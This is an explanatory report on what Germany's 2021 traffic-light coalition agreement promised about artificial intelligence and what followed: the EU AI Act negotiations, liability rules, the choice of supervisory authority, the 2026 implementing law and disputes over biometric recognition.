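# Artificial intelligence in Germany's 2021 coalition agreement: what was promised and what was done

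## The coalition agreement and its passages on AI

Before governing together, German parties negotiate a coalition agreement (Koalitionsvertrag), which sets out the laws they plan to pass and how they will divide the ministries. After the federal election of September 2021, the Social Democrats (SPD), the Greens (Bündnis 90/Die Grünen) and the Free Democrats (FDP), a liberal party close to business, took about two months to write theirs. The 177-page agreement is called *Mehr Fortschritt wagen* (2021) ("Dare more progress"), which plays on a phrase of Chancellor Willy Brandt's from 1969. The parties presented it on 24 November 2021 and took office on 8 December under Chancellor Olaf Scholz of the SPD. Germans called the government the traffic-light coalition (Ampel), after the party colours. Most of what the three parties agreed on artificial intelligence is in one paragraph on page 18, with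 single sentences on research, work, policing and weapons later in the text.

The government collapsed before the end of its term. On 6 November 2024, after months of argument about the budget, Scholz dismissed the FDP's finance minister, Christian Lindner, and the FDP left the coalition. The SPD and Greens governed without a majority until voters elected a new Bundestag, the federal parliament, on 23 February 2025. The early end did extra damage because, under a rule called discontinuity, bills that the Bundestag has not passed by the end of its term lapse, and a new government must reintroduce any it wants. The rule applies only to German bills, so it did not affect the EU's AI Act, which had come into force in August 2024.

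### How the three parties bound one another

A coalition agreement is politically but not legally binding, so citizens, companies and coalition partners cannot sue to enforce it. On page 173 of the 2021 agreement, the SPD, Greens and FDP committed themselves to turning what they had agreed into government action throughout the Bundestag's 20th term. A party that broke this commitment risked a dispute with its partners or, in the last resort, the end of the coalition.

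In practice, the procedural rules on pages 173 to 177 mattered more than the general commitment. The cabinet would decide by consensus, so two partners could not outvote the third. In the Bundestag, the three parliamentary groups had to vote the same way, in committee and in the chamber, even on questions the agreement did not cover. The parties expressly ruled out changing majorities. The constitution leaves every deputy free to vote by conscience, so this too was a political undertaking. A Green who wanted stricter rules on facial recognition therefore could not seek opposition votes, and neither could a Free Democrat who wanted looser rules for companies. Each party had a veto, and the cabinet would have to settle the meaning of any sentence the parties had read differently in November 2021.

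On page 176, the partners also promised to coordinate closely in advance and present a united front towards the EU institutions. When German ministers fail to agree, Germany usually abstains in EU votes. This has happened so often that diplomats call an abstention a "German vote".

Pages 176 and 177 of the agreement list which party got which ministries. The FDP took Justice, Transport and Digital Affairs, Education and Research, and Finance, which made it responsible for civil law, digital policy, research funding and the budget. The Greens took the Economy ministry, the Foreign Office and the Environment ministry, which also handled consumer protection. The SPD took the chancellorship and the Interior, Labour and Defence ministries. The federal police forces therefore answered to an SPD minister, and the Greens and the FDP, which had campaigned harder against surveillance, could only object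 from outside the ministry.

### The AI Act as the Commission proposed it

The coalition negotiators wrote with the EU's proposed AI Act in mind. The European Commission had put it forward in April 2021 as a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. The Act takes a risk-based approach, in which duties increase with the danger of a use.

The Commission put a short list of prohibited practices at the top. It wanted to ban harmful subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups such as children, and social scoring by public authorities. It also wanted to ban police from using live remote biometric identification (in practice mostly facial recognition) in public places, with exceptions for cases such as missing children, terrorist threats and suspects in serious crimes.

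The next category was high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, rates creditworthiness, helps to decide on welfare benefits or supports police work. Their makers would have to manage risks, check their training data, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that they met these requirements before putting the product on the market. Such requirements are called ex-ante regulation because they apply before sale or use, whereas liability applies after harm. The Commission asked only for transparency for chatbots, deepfakes and a few other uses, so that people know they are dealing with a machine or with artificial images. All other uses, such as spam filters, would face no new duties.

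The Commission only proposes EU laws. In the Council, the member states' ministers then agree on a common position, called the general approach, and the European Parliament votes on its own position. Negotiators for both institutions work out a single text with the Commission in the trilogue, and Parliament and Council must each pass that text in a final vote. In the Council, a law of this kind needs the support of at least 55 per cent of the states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Germany is the largest member and its position carries weight, but it cannot pass or block a law alone. The coalition's promises about the content of EU law were therefore promises about how German ministers would argue and vote.

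### The passages, page by page

The verbs in the German text give some indication of how firm each promise is. "Wir werden" (we will) or a plain present tense such as "wir führen ein" (we introduce) marks a commitment. "Wir wollen" (we want) and "wir setzen auf" (we rely on) mark aims. "Wir prüfen" (we examine) commits the government only to examining a proposal.

The paragraph on page 18, under the heading "Digitale Schlüsseltechnologien" (key digital technologies), begins with a promise by the three parties to "measurably" strengthen investment in AI, quantum technologies, cybersecurity, distributed ledgers, robotics and other technologies of the future. The promise is firm in form, but the parties gave no starting figure, target or date, so "measurably" adds very little. They also promised to support cooperation among strong European research centres, "especially in AI". Public administration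 would use digital innovations, and the coalition would create the necessary legal bases and transparency.

The agreement then states without qualification, "We support the European AI Act," but sets out conditions immediately afterwards. The parties relied on a multi-level, risk-based approach, would safeguard digital civil rights and above all freedom from discrimination, would define liability rules, and would avoid "innovationshemmende ex-ante-Regulierung" (innovation-hampering ex-ante regulation). The adjective is ambiguous. The coalition may have thought that all ex-ante rules hamper innovation and wanted none of them, or it may have objected only to those that do. The first reading conflicts with the coalition's support for the Act, since the duties for high-risk systems are ex-ante rules. German ministers took this ambiguity into the negotiations in Brussels.

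In the paragraph's last and most far-reaching sentence, the parties write that biometric recognition in public spaces and automated state scoring by AI "sind europarechtlich auszuschließen" (must be ruled out by European law). The wording does not specify who must act, so it could be a promise to obtain these bans, to ask for them, or to vote against an AI Act that lacked them. The ban on biometric recognition is much broader than the one in the Commission's draft. It has no exceptions for the police, and it covers recordings as well as live images, and private operators as well as the state. The parties were more careful on scoring, where the word "staatliche" (state) leaves private credit agencies outside the ban.

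Page 20 of the agreement lists six fields for future research. The fourth, under the heading of technological sovereignty (roughly the ability to do without foreign suppliers), gives AI and quantum technology as examples. The parties attached no programme to AI there. The nearest figure is on page 19, where they aim for spending on research and development as a whole to reach 3.5 per cent of gross domestic product by 2025.

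Page 72 has two sentences on AI at work. The coalition said it would rely on a "human-centred approach", social and economic innovation and the common good in shaping AI at work, and that it supported the EU's risk-based approach. These are general aims that would be hard to fail. On page 17 the parties made a firmer promise that affects AI at work. They undertook to create rules on employee data protection, which would govern, among other things, how employers may analyse data about their staff. The Labour and Interior ministries had a draft law ready in October 2024, but the coalition collapsed a month later and the draft never reached the Bundestag.

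Page 109 covers biometrics again, this time under domestic security. The parties wrote that video surveillance could supplement the police at crime hotspots, but they rejected blanket video surveillance and "den Einsatz von biometrischer Erfassung zu Überwachungszwecken", the use of biometric capture for surveillance purposes. They added that the state must guarantee a right to anonymity in public spaces and on the internet. Whereas page 18 concerns recognition in public spaces for any purpose and refers to European law, this passage is limited to surveillance and does not mention the EU, so it reads as a rule for the coalition's own conduct in Germany. The wording leaves unclear whether a police search through recordings after a crime counts as "surveillance".

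On page 145, the parties rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are "vollständig der Verfügung des Menschen entzogen", completely removed from human control, and promised to push actively for their international "Ächtung", a word that covers moral condemnation as well as a legal ban. The word "vollständig" narrows the pledge considerably, because a drone that picks its own targets after a soldier sends it into a defined area is arguably still under some human control. Germany took much the same line at the UN. With France and other European states, it argued for outlawing weapons wholly outside human control and regulating the rest, and in December 2023 it voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject. No ban followed while the coalition governed. The talks in Geneva run under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a single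 state can block an agreement. In November 2026, five years after the pledge, the members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit themselves to binding rules, as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Belgium and Ireland, had proposed going straight to negotiations on a rulebook. Germany, by then under a different government, was not among them.

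On page 146, the SPD, Greens and FDP promised early arms-control initiatives for new weapons technology, including biotechnology, hypersonic missiles and AI. The wording "werden wir ergreifen" ("we will take") makes this one of the firmer AI promises in the text, although the parties set no date and left the initiatives unspecified. Three pages later, they agreed to allow armed drones for the German military within the same term, subject to conditions and international law. They evidently saw no contradiction, since the weapons they had rejected were those beyond human control.

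The clearest example of a promise to examine an issue is on page 170, where the coalition said it would "promptly" examine how to make credit scoring more transparent for the people being rated, and would soon act on any recommendations. The passage does not mention AI, and it covers only transparency, not whether anyone may use the scores to decide on a loan or a contract.

None of these passages specifies a sum of money for AI or provides for a public register of the AI systems that state bodies use. They name no authority to supervise AI, although the Commission's proposal already obliged each member state to designate one. They also do not address general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots. This omission is understandable, since the Commission's draft had no rules for such models either and ChatGPT appeared only a year later. But it left the coalition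 partners without an agreed position when these models became a main point of dispute in the AI Act negotiations of 2023.

### First reactions

A day after the coalition agreement was presented, the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband) published *Die Richtung stimmt* ("The direction is right", 2021). The association welcomed the choice of AI as a key technology and the plans for late-stage start-up funding and a data institute. It criticized the agreement for again having few measurable indicators or concrete plans, and said the previous government had shown how little promises are worth without them. It had also hoped for flagship AI projects, but the agreement contained none. Its president, Jörg Bienert, called the implementation of the earlier AI and data strategies wholly inadequate.

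AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, responded in *A paradigm shift in German digital policies?* It called the two bans on page 18 encouraging and hoped they would not be weakened in EU negotiations, but it wanted a total ban on biometric mass surveillance. It was more critical of the passages on the state's own use of automation. On page 9 the coalition planned to legislate for automated procedures that require no application from the citizen, and on page 15 it gave priority to paying out a new basic child allowance automatically. A faulty or discriminatory system in these areas would harm people who depend on the money. AlgorithmWatch therefore asked for public registers and a mandatory impact assessment of every automated decision system in the public sector, and found neither in the agreement. It also wanted far more than an examination of credit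 scoring. It asked for people to have free digital access to their stored data and scores, and for supervisors to check regularly whether the scoring methods are legal.

The two critics wanted different things but identified the same weakness. The text was least specific about the coalition's own spending and administration, which the coalition could have settled without consulting the EU.

### Two counts of kept promises

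Two organisations later tried to measure how much of the programme the government carried out. In *Mehr Koalition wagen*, a study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, with the University of Trier, Vehrkamp and Matthieß (2023) counted 453 promises across the whole agreement that were concrete enough to check, compared with 296 in the 2018 agreement. By 16 August 2023, after some 20 months in office, the government had fully kept 141 and partly kept 33, together 38 per cent. Another 117, or 26 per cent, were under way, and the study includes these in its headline figure of 64 per cent.

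The 117 include 62 promises on which the coalition had taken first steps but whose outcome was unclear, a category that Vehrkamp and Matthieß had not used for the previous government. Without those, the share is about half. The previous government had kept 52 per cent of its promises by the same point, though its list was much shorter. To test whether the coalition had kept the easy promises first, Vehrkamp and Matthieß asked six political scientists to weight the promises by political importance. With this weighting, the share kept rose slightly, to 40 per cent. In a survey of July 2023, only 12 per cent of Germans believed that governments carry out all or a large part of what they put into coalition agreements.

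The second count covers only digital policy and runs to the end of the term. Bitkom, the trade association of the German digital industry, followed 334 projects from August 2023 to February 2025. Of these, 186 came from the coalition agreement, 146 came from the government's digital strategy of August 2022, and two were added later. According to Bitkom's *Monitor Digitalpolitik* (2025), the government completed 126 projects (38 per cent), began 173 without finishing them, and never began 35. It completed 71 of the 186 projects from the coalition agreement, also 38 per cent, but 29 of the 35 it never began were from the agreement. Bitkom attributed the difference to the digital strategy's more concrete goals, each of which had a responsible ministry.

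The ministries that mattered for AI had uneven results. By Bitkom's count, Labour completed 13 of its 23 projects, Justice 11 of 24, Research 20 of 50, the Digital ministry 15 of 52 and Interior 18 of 73. Bitkom (2025) mainly blamed scattered responsibilities and called for a proper digital ministry. As a lobby for some 2,200 member companies, it had an interest in that conclusion, but it decided doubtful cases in the government's favour.

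Neither count is much use for judging the AI promises one by one. Bitkom checked whether a measure had happened but not how good it was, so a weak law scores the same as a good one. It also left stalled and failed projects in the "begun" column, along with declarations too vague to assess, which Vehrkamp and Matthieß excluded from the start. "We support the European AI Act" would therefore tend to be missing from their count and stay in Bitkom's "begun" column. The bans on page 18 also depended on 26 other governments and the European Parliament, so a tally of results could credit a German minister who did nothing for them and fault one who fought hard.

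## The EU AI Act: from support in principle to the final vote

The coalition supported the AI Act but wanted to avoid "innovation-hampering" ex-ante regulation, a phrase that could mean all ex-ante rules or only some of them.

Under the Act as adopted, the maker of software that screens job applications, for example, must meet several requirements before selling it. The maker must look for risks (the tool might mark down women who took parental leave, for instance), check the training data for bias, write technical documentation, build in logging and make sure that a recruiter can overrule the result. The maker then declares that the tool meets the requirements, attaches the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. No authority has to approve the tool first, because the maker certifies the tool's compliance itself.

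If the coalition rejected every ex-ante rule, the maker of a hiring tool could sell it immediately and would be held responsible only later, if an unsuccessful applicant sued or an authority intervened. If the coalition rejected only ex-ante rules that hamper innovation, the maker would still have duties to meet before selling it, but German ministers would try to reduce them, perhaps through simpler paperwork for small firms or an exemption for software that only converts CVs into a common format.

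Hardly anyone in the government defended the first reading outright. The FDP's digital minister, Volker Wissing, came closest. The best record of his position is the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023), the minutes of the 13 December 2023 meeting of the Digital Committee, which was responsible for the Act. Wissing told the committee that Europe should not become the most strictly regulated market and praised a G7 code of conduct for AI developers as the right approach. A deputy of the far-right AfD recalled Wissing saying earlier that a failure of the Act would be "less dramatic" than people thought, because what mattered was getting it right. Wissing also said that AI had to be regulated, but cleverly.

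At the same meeting, Franziska Brantner, a Green state secretary in the Economy ministry, used the agreement's adjective in a narrow sense. She said the Act would have hampered innovation if it had covered research and development. She welcomed transparency duties, because small firms that build high-risk products on someone else's model need information from that model's developer. The SPD's deputies mainly asked how the Act would classify large models and who would enforce it. So the FDP leaned towards the first reading, while the Greens and the SPD used the second.

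### Support with reservations, 2022 and 2023

The member states adopted the general approach unanimously on 6 December 2022. Germany voted for it and added a three-sentence statement, which the Council circulated as *Erklärung Deutschlands* (2022). In it, Germany supported the text, saw room for improvement "in individual aspects", and trusted that the negotiators would weigh these aspects seriously in the talks with Parliament. The statement does not list the changes Germany wanted but refers to a written opinion of 8 November 2022, which dealt with biometric identification among other things. Such statements have no legal effect on the text. This one probably served a domestic purpose, since it allowed the three coalition parties to agree to vote yes despite their different reservations.

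In August 2023, eight months after the Council vote and with the trilogue already under way, the opposition Left party pressed the federal government for specifics with more than thirty questions about its position. The government often replied that it was still examining the matter or that the ministries had not yet agreed (Bundesregierung, 2023). It gave such answers on emotion recognition and on Parliament's plan to make developers disclose their use of copyrighted training data.

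The government's answer on the ex-ante question, however, was fairly clear. The Left had asked whether it accepted that outside authorities could check most high-risk systems only after they were on the market. The government replied that the EU's usual product-safety system had worked well and that it saw no reason to depart from it for AI. Under that system, manufacturers must meet requirements before sale, mostly certify their own compliance, and face inspections afterwards. The government thus accepted ex-ante duties on companies but declined to add ex-ante checks by the state. This is the second reading of page 18, and all three parties had signed off on it. The government also wanted to go beyond ordinary product law in one respect, by giving rights to people affected by AI systems.

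The government also said that it did not consider foundation models, as general-purpose models were then called, high-risk as such, because they have no specific purpose and the risk-based approach classifies systems by purpose. It pointed to the rules for "general-purpose AI systems" already in the general approach as an answer to the risks. It said that any requirements for generative AI should be proportionate and should not lead European developers to postpone their work. The government gave no sign in its reply that Germany would soon argue for replacing legal duties with codes of conduct.

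### The paper with France and Italy

In November 2023, in the last weeks of the trilogue, Germany, France and Italy sent the Spanish Council presidency a joint paper that grew out of a meeting of their economy ministers in Rome. When a Christian Democrat deputy asked in December which ministry had written the German part, Brantner and Klaus Meyer-Cabri of the Justice ministry insisted that it was the whole government's position.

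The three governments argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI because the danger lies in how people use the technology, not in the technology itself. They opposed untested rules for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would have to publish model cards, short documents describing a model's capabilities, its limits and how it was tested. An AI governance body could check the cards. The EU would impose no sanctions at first but could introduce them later if developers kept breaking the codes. The governments also rejected a two-tier approach, in which the most powerful models would face stricter rules.

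The phrase "mandatory self-regulation" is awkward, because an obligation without a penalty is close to a voluntary one. Even before the paper circulated, officials working for Parliament's negotiators had walked out of a technical meeting on 10 November when large member states resisted any binding rules for these models. Critics also objected that if a model's developer has no firm duties, the burden falls on the companies that build products with it, which are often small and cannot inspect the model. The maker of a CV-screening tool, for example, would have to vouch for a language model it had bought from a much larger firm. Others suspected that Berlin and Paris were protecting two start-ups, Aleph Alpha of Heidelberg and Mistral of Paris. Supporters argued that Europe had few developers of its own, and that fixed rules for such a young technology would soon be out of date.

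Together, the three countries have almost half of the EU's population. At least four states with 35 per cent of the population can block a law of this kind by refusing to support it, so the three needed only one more.

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. Five days later the government told the Digital Committee that the deal was close to what it had wanted, though nobody in Berlin had the full text yet. Reinhard Brandl of the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) thought that large parts of the joint paper were missing from the deal. Brantner replied that the paper had made "a very noticeable difference".

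| Point | What Germany asked for in late 2023 | What the Act contains |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the rules | Codes of conduct that developers must adopt | Legal duties; a code of practice is one way to show compliance |
| Information | Model cards | Technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of training data |
| Stricter tier | None | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity for models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 computing operations in training |
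| Penalties | None at first | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |
| Open-source models | Scepticism towards an exemption | Exempt from most documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk |

Germany lost on most of these points. Brantner told the committee that the government had never wanted to keep the models out of the regulation, only to handle the smaller ones through codes of practice, and described the two tiers as a sensible, adaptable arrangement. That is hard to reconcile with the joint paper, in which the government had opposed two tiers. Meyer-Cabri made the more modest and better-supported claim that the initiative had left one group of models less regulated than Parliament had intended. Parliament had wanted every developer of a foundation model to assess and reduce its risks. Under the Act, only developers of models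 with systemic risk must do so. At the time, according to Brantner, that meant GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, so a smaller developer such as Aleph Alpha was exempt from this requirement. It is difficult to establish how much of this was due to the paper, since other governments had also wanted lighter rules.

Thomas Jarzombek of the CDU/CSU called the deal the "worst of both worlds", saying it was too permissive on biometrics and too bureaucratic on AI models. Brantner denied that it was too bureaucratic on models and said the government had feared worse.

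### The votes of 2024

The coalition's unity broke down in January. When the final text arrived, Wissing and others in the FDP questioned whether it was too burdensome for companies, and a German abstention became a real possibility. Under the coalition's consensus rule, one party's doubts could force an abstention, which has the same effect in the Council as a vote against. France also had reservations.

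On 30 January 2024 Wissing announced that Germany would agree, and pointed to improvements for small and medium-sized companies. The ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the text on 2 February. The FDP had gained little from the delay, because the negotiators had settled the main compromises in December and did not reopen them. The party could still influence how Germany would apply the Act, and Meyer-Cabri had already told the Digital Committee that "low in bureaucracy" would be a watchword in that work.

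The European Parliament passed the Act on 13 March 2024 and the Council adopted it on 21 May, again with Germany's vote. Germany had therefore kept the coalition agreement's pledge, "We support the European AI Act", at both formal stages in the Council, in 2022 and 2024. In between, the government came close to withholding its support over the same concern about innovation that the agreement raised in the sentence after the pledge.

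### Liability rules

The coalition had also promised to "define liability rules", without specifying whose liability or for what. The European Commission made two proposals on liability in September 2022. In the German government, the Justice Ministry under the FDP's Marco Buschmann was responsible for liability law.

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped people harmed by AI systems bring fault-based claims under national law. Victims often cannot prove what went wrong inside an AI system, so courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a company had breached a relevant duty, such as one in the AI Act, the court could have presumed that the breach led to the harmful output. The company could have rebutted this presumption, and the victim would still have had to show that the output caused the damage.

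The governments did little work on the proposed directive while they negotiated the AI Act, and it never reached a Council vote, where Germany would have had to take a position. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the directive because it saw no prospect of an agreement, and it did so later that year.

The second proposal became law in October 2024 as the revised Product Liability Directive. The directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not at fault, and the new version expressly covers software, including AI. It also makes claims easier to prove in technically complex cases. Member states must apply it to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026.

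The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. A job applicant rejected by a biased CV-screening tool suffers none of these, and so has to rely on German equal-treatment law, which eases the burden of proof somewhat, and on the right to an explanation in the AI Act. It is odd that the new liability rules do not cover discrimination, since freedom from discrimination was the civil right that the coalition parties had singled out on page 18.

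### Who should supervise AI in Germany

In December 2023 the government had not yet chosen an authority to enforce the Act in Germany. Armand Zorn of the SPD urged the government to hurry. Tabea Rößner, the committee's Green chair, warned that Germany already had about 200 bodies dealing with product safety.

The two main candidates to supervise the Act in Germany were the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) and the data protection authorities. The agency, which regulates electricity, gas, telecommunications, post and railways, is a single federal body, knows how to deal with companies, and was already taking on the supervision of online platforms. The data protection authorities, one federal and the others in the states (Länder), claimed the task in a joint paper of May 2024. They had long experience with fundamental rights and strong guarantees of independence, and the Act gives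 them a special role where police, border and justice authorities use high-risk AI. Companies feared that so many authorities would interpret the same rule differently. The Digital Committee considered supervision, among other questions, at a hearing on 15 May 2024 about the leeway the Act left to Germany.

The ministries favoured the Network Agency, but their draft of the law needed to enforce the Act dates from December 2024, after the FDP had left the government. The draft never reached the Bundestag, so the coalition, which had helped to negotiate the Act for two years, left office without an enforcement law.

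The Christian Democrats and the SPD formed the next government in May 2025, under Chancellor Friedrich Merz, and set up a separate Digital ministry (BMDS). In September the ministry produced its first draft of a law to implement the AI Act, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung* (BMDS 2025). By then Germany had missed the EU's deadline of 2 August 2025 for naming its authorities. The Greens, now in opposition, attacked the delay in an October 2025 motion, *Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz ermöglichen* (Lenhard, von Notz and colleagues 2025), which Brantner also signed. The motion called for more staff at the Network Agency, an independent advisory council and a public register of AI in the federal administration. It did not mention the Greens' own part in the delay, though their party had run the Economy ministry until that May.

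The cabinet adopted the bill on 11 February 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Federal Government draft bill to implement EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Bundestag's digital committee held its hearing on 23 March. Most of the controversy concerned a new three-member chamber inside the Network Agency, which would supervise high-risk AI in policing, migration, the courts and elections. Pia Sombetzki of AlgorithmWatch wanted the data protection authorities to do this instead. In *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung* (2026), Sombetzki pointed out that the bill declared the chamber completely independent but did not explain how that would work. Its members are the agency's president and two vice-presidents, and the government makes the final decision on their appointment. The Bundestag, by contrast, elects the federal data protection commissioner, who also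 has a separate budget. Sombetzki added that one vice-president was responsible only for energy, which has little bearing on judging police software.

The objection did not prevail, though it is a serious one, because the chamber has to supervise bodies that belong to the same government. The Bundesrat, which represents the Länder governments, made a different request in its opinion of 27 March, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). It wanted the Network Agency to be responsible for AI in machines, toys and other regulated products as well, but the final law leaves these with the existing product-safety authorities.

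The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) records that in committee on 10 June the CDU/CSU and the SPD voted for the bill, the AfD and the Greens voted against it, and the Left abstained. The SPD and the Greens, former partners in the traffic-light coalition, were therefore on opposite sides, and the third partner, the FDP, was no longer in the Bundestag. Germany's law came into force almost a year late. According to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026), the Bundestag passed it on 11 June, the Bundesrat consented on 10 July, and it took effect on 29 July, the day after publication.

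As published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) makes the Network Agency the default supervisor, with quite a few exceptions. The financial regulator BaFin supervises AI in banking and insurance, and the Länder supervise AI in their own public bodies and in journalism. The Network Agency is therefore in charge when a private company uses a CV-screening tool, but a Land authority is in charge when a Land ministry uses the same tool. The agency also runs a central complaints office and a centre that coordinates the authorities.

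The exception for federal tax authorities looks particularly weak. If the agency suspects that one of them is breaking the AI Act, it may act only with the Finance ministry's agreement. If the two cannot agree within a deadline, the case passes to the ministry, which then supervises its own administration. There is also no general public register of state AI systems, although AlgorithmWatch had been asking for one since 2021. The committee added a register, but it is non-public and covers only high-risk AI in critical infrastructure.

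### The postponed duties

The high-risk duties were due to apply to most systems from 2 August 2026, four days after the German law came into force. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of its Digital Omnibus package, because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. The Merz government had called for a delay, while the Greens' motion had demanded the original timetable. *KI-Verordnung* (2026), from the business site Mittelstand Cafe, reported that the postponement was in place by August 2026. The duties will now apply to CV-screening tools and other stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

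As of December 2026, Germany's supervisor has only part of its work to do. The Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025, though Sombetzki noted that nobody in Germany could enforce them effectively without a supervisory structure. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission enforces those. The ex-ante rules that the coalition had struggled over do not yet bind the maker of a CV-screening tool. The Bundestag committee also added to the law a requirement to evaluate the new structure within 18 months. The evaluation is therefore due by the end of January 2028, when the first high-risk duties will have applied for about eight weeks.

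## Biometric recognition and automated scoring

The coalition agreement contains two independent promises on biometrics. On page 18, the SPD, Greens and FDP wanted EU law to rule out biometric recognition in public spaces, which would have bound all 27 member states. On page 109, they rejected biometric capture "for surveillance purposes" and promised to guarantee anonymity in public and on the internet. Keeping the second promise mainly meant not giving the German police new powers.

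Much of the later dispute was about the distinction between live and retrospective identification. In live identification, cameras in a place such as a railway station compare every passing face with a watch list, and officers can immediately stop anyone who matches. In retrospective identification, after an incident such as a robbery, police search a database for a suspect's face taken from a recording. German police already did this routinely, using a database at the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) that held facial images of 3.6 million people in early 2023.

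The parties also had to decide how much to restrict later governments. Under an EU-wide ban, the Bundestag could not allow live recognition even if a new majority wanted it. An EU law can instead forbid the practice only until a member state passes a law permitting it. Germany could then keep live recognition illegal for as long as it passed no such law.

### What Germany asked for in Brussels

In a written answer to the Bundestag, the government called the page 18 passage decisive for its position on the AI Act and quoted the sentence on biometrics. On 16 March 2022 Christian Meyer-Seitz, a department head in the Justice ministry, told the Digital Committee that Germany would refrain from remote biometric identification, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2022). Meyer-Seitz noted that the exceptions in the draft Act would apply only where national law authorised them. This assurance about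 German law was consistent with page 109 but fell short of page 18, since other states would remain free to use the technology.

The government set out its position in detail in a paper dated 8 November 2022. It wanted to rule out live identification, but insisted that EU law must not exclude retrospective identification, for example when police evaluate evidence. The civil rights organisation Digitalcourage published the paper two months later, and the technology blog Basic Thinking (2023) called the position a breach of the coalition agreement. The wording supports this charge, since the coalition parties had written "europarechtlich auszuschließen" (to be ruled out by European law), while in Basic Thinking's German version of the paper the government wanted retrospective searches "europarechtlich nicht ausgeschlossen" (not ruled out by European law).

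Elsewhere in the paper, the government took a stricter position and asked for a ban in principle on software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, and on AI that scores debtors or people claiming social housing.

On the day the paper was dated, 24 civil society organisations wrote an open letter urging the government to keep its promise. The letter, which the Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works published as *Biometrische Überwachung im öffentlich zugänglichen Raum* (2022), listed four gaps in the Council's draft: the ban covered only live identification, it applied only to the police and those acting for them, it had many exceptions, and states could escape the whole Act by invoking national security. Germany voted for the general approach four weeks later. In its accompanying statement, the *Erklärung Deutschlands*, the government referred to the November paper and so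 also maintained its demand to keep retrospective searches legal.

When the Left party asked in 2023 how this fitted the coalition agreement, the federal government denied that it had deviated from the agreement. It argued that the agreement rejects biometric capture "for surveillance purposes", and that Germany had only opposed an EU ban on retrospective searches. Any use by German authorities would still need a legal basis that complied with the constitution.

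This is a reasonable defence of the government's record on the page 109 commitment, if searching for evidence after a crime is not surveillance. It does not answer the charge about page 18, where the parties did not limit their commitment to surveillance. The government could have argued that officers who search a recording at their desks are not recognising anyone "in public spaces", but it did not, so the critics were right about page 18.

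### What Article 5 allows

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban live recognition without exception and to tightly limit retrospective searches. Most member states wanted their police to have more leeway, and Parliament's negotiators gave up the complete ban in the trilogue that December.

Article 5 of the Act forbids the police to use live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a real threat of a terrorist attack, and to search for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In urgent cases the police may begin without approval, but they must request it within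 24 hours. Each exception applies only in member states that have passed a law permitting it.

Critics complained in a paper submitted to the Bundestag that the exceptions largely cancel the ban, because police may look for people who are merely suspects. That is true, although the list of crimes excludes minor offences.

The Act allows retrospective identification but classes it as high-risk. Police who use it to search for a suspect must ask a court or authority for approval within 48 hours, except when they are first trying to identify a face in the evidence. Two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but lawmakers can waive this requirement for police and migration authorities. These duties take effect in December 2027.

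An expert statement to the Bundestag's Interior Committee questioned the lighter treatment of retrospective matching because it too can do lasting harm to fundamental rights. With enough recordings, for example, officers could work out weeks later who had attended a demonstration.

All four gaps that the 24 organisations had identified are in the final Act, which Germany voted for. For example, a supermarket that scans its customers' faces falls outside the ban on live recognition and has to comply with data protection law instead. The coalition could have narrowed some of the gaps at home, since the Act expressly lets member states restrict retrospective searches further, but within months of the final vote it was working to expand such searches.

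### The security package of 2024

On 23 August 2024 a man stabbed three people to death at a street festival in Solingen, in western Germany. The suspect was a Syrian asylum seeker, and the Islamic State group claimed the attack. Within a week the coalition announced a "security package" on asylum, weapons and police powers. One of its two bills would have allowed the BKA and the federal police to compare the faces and voices of people they were looking for with publicly accessible online material.

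The idea of giving police this power predated the attack. Daniela Klette, a former member of the left-wing terrorist group Red Army Faction, had been in hiding for about thirty years when a journalist ran old photographs of her through PimEyes, a commercial face search engine, and found pictures of her with a capoeira group in Berlin. After police arrested Klette in February 2024, supporters of the new power asked why officers could not run the same kind of search.

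The bill excluded live recognition. After experts criticised it, the coalition parties added a court-order requirement and limited searches to more serious offences. The bill still conflicted with page 109 of the coalition agreement, where the parties had promised to guarantee anonymity both in public and "on the internet", because a search of this kind would cover everyone whose face appears online. The AI Act, by contrast, does not count the internet as a public space, because the term covers only physical places.

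The Bundestag passed both bills on 18 October 2024. On the same day the Bundesrat approved the bill on asylum and weapons but refused its consent to the one on police powers. Länder governments led by the Christian Democrats wanted the police to have more powers, including access to stored internet connection data, and concern for civil liberties played little part in the refusal. The coalition broke up less than three weeks later, before it could negotiate a compromise.

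### Live recognition in Frankfurt and in the federal police

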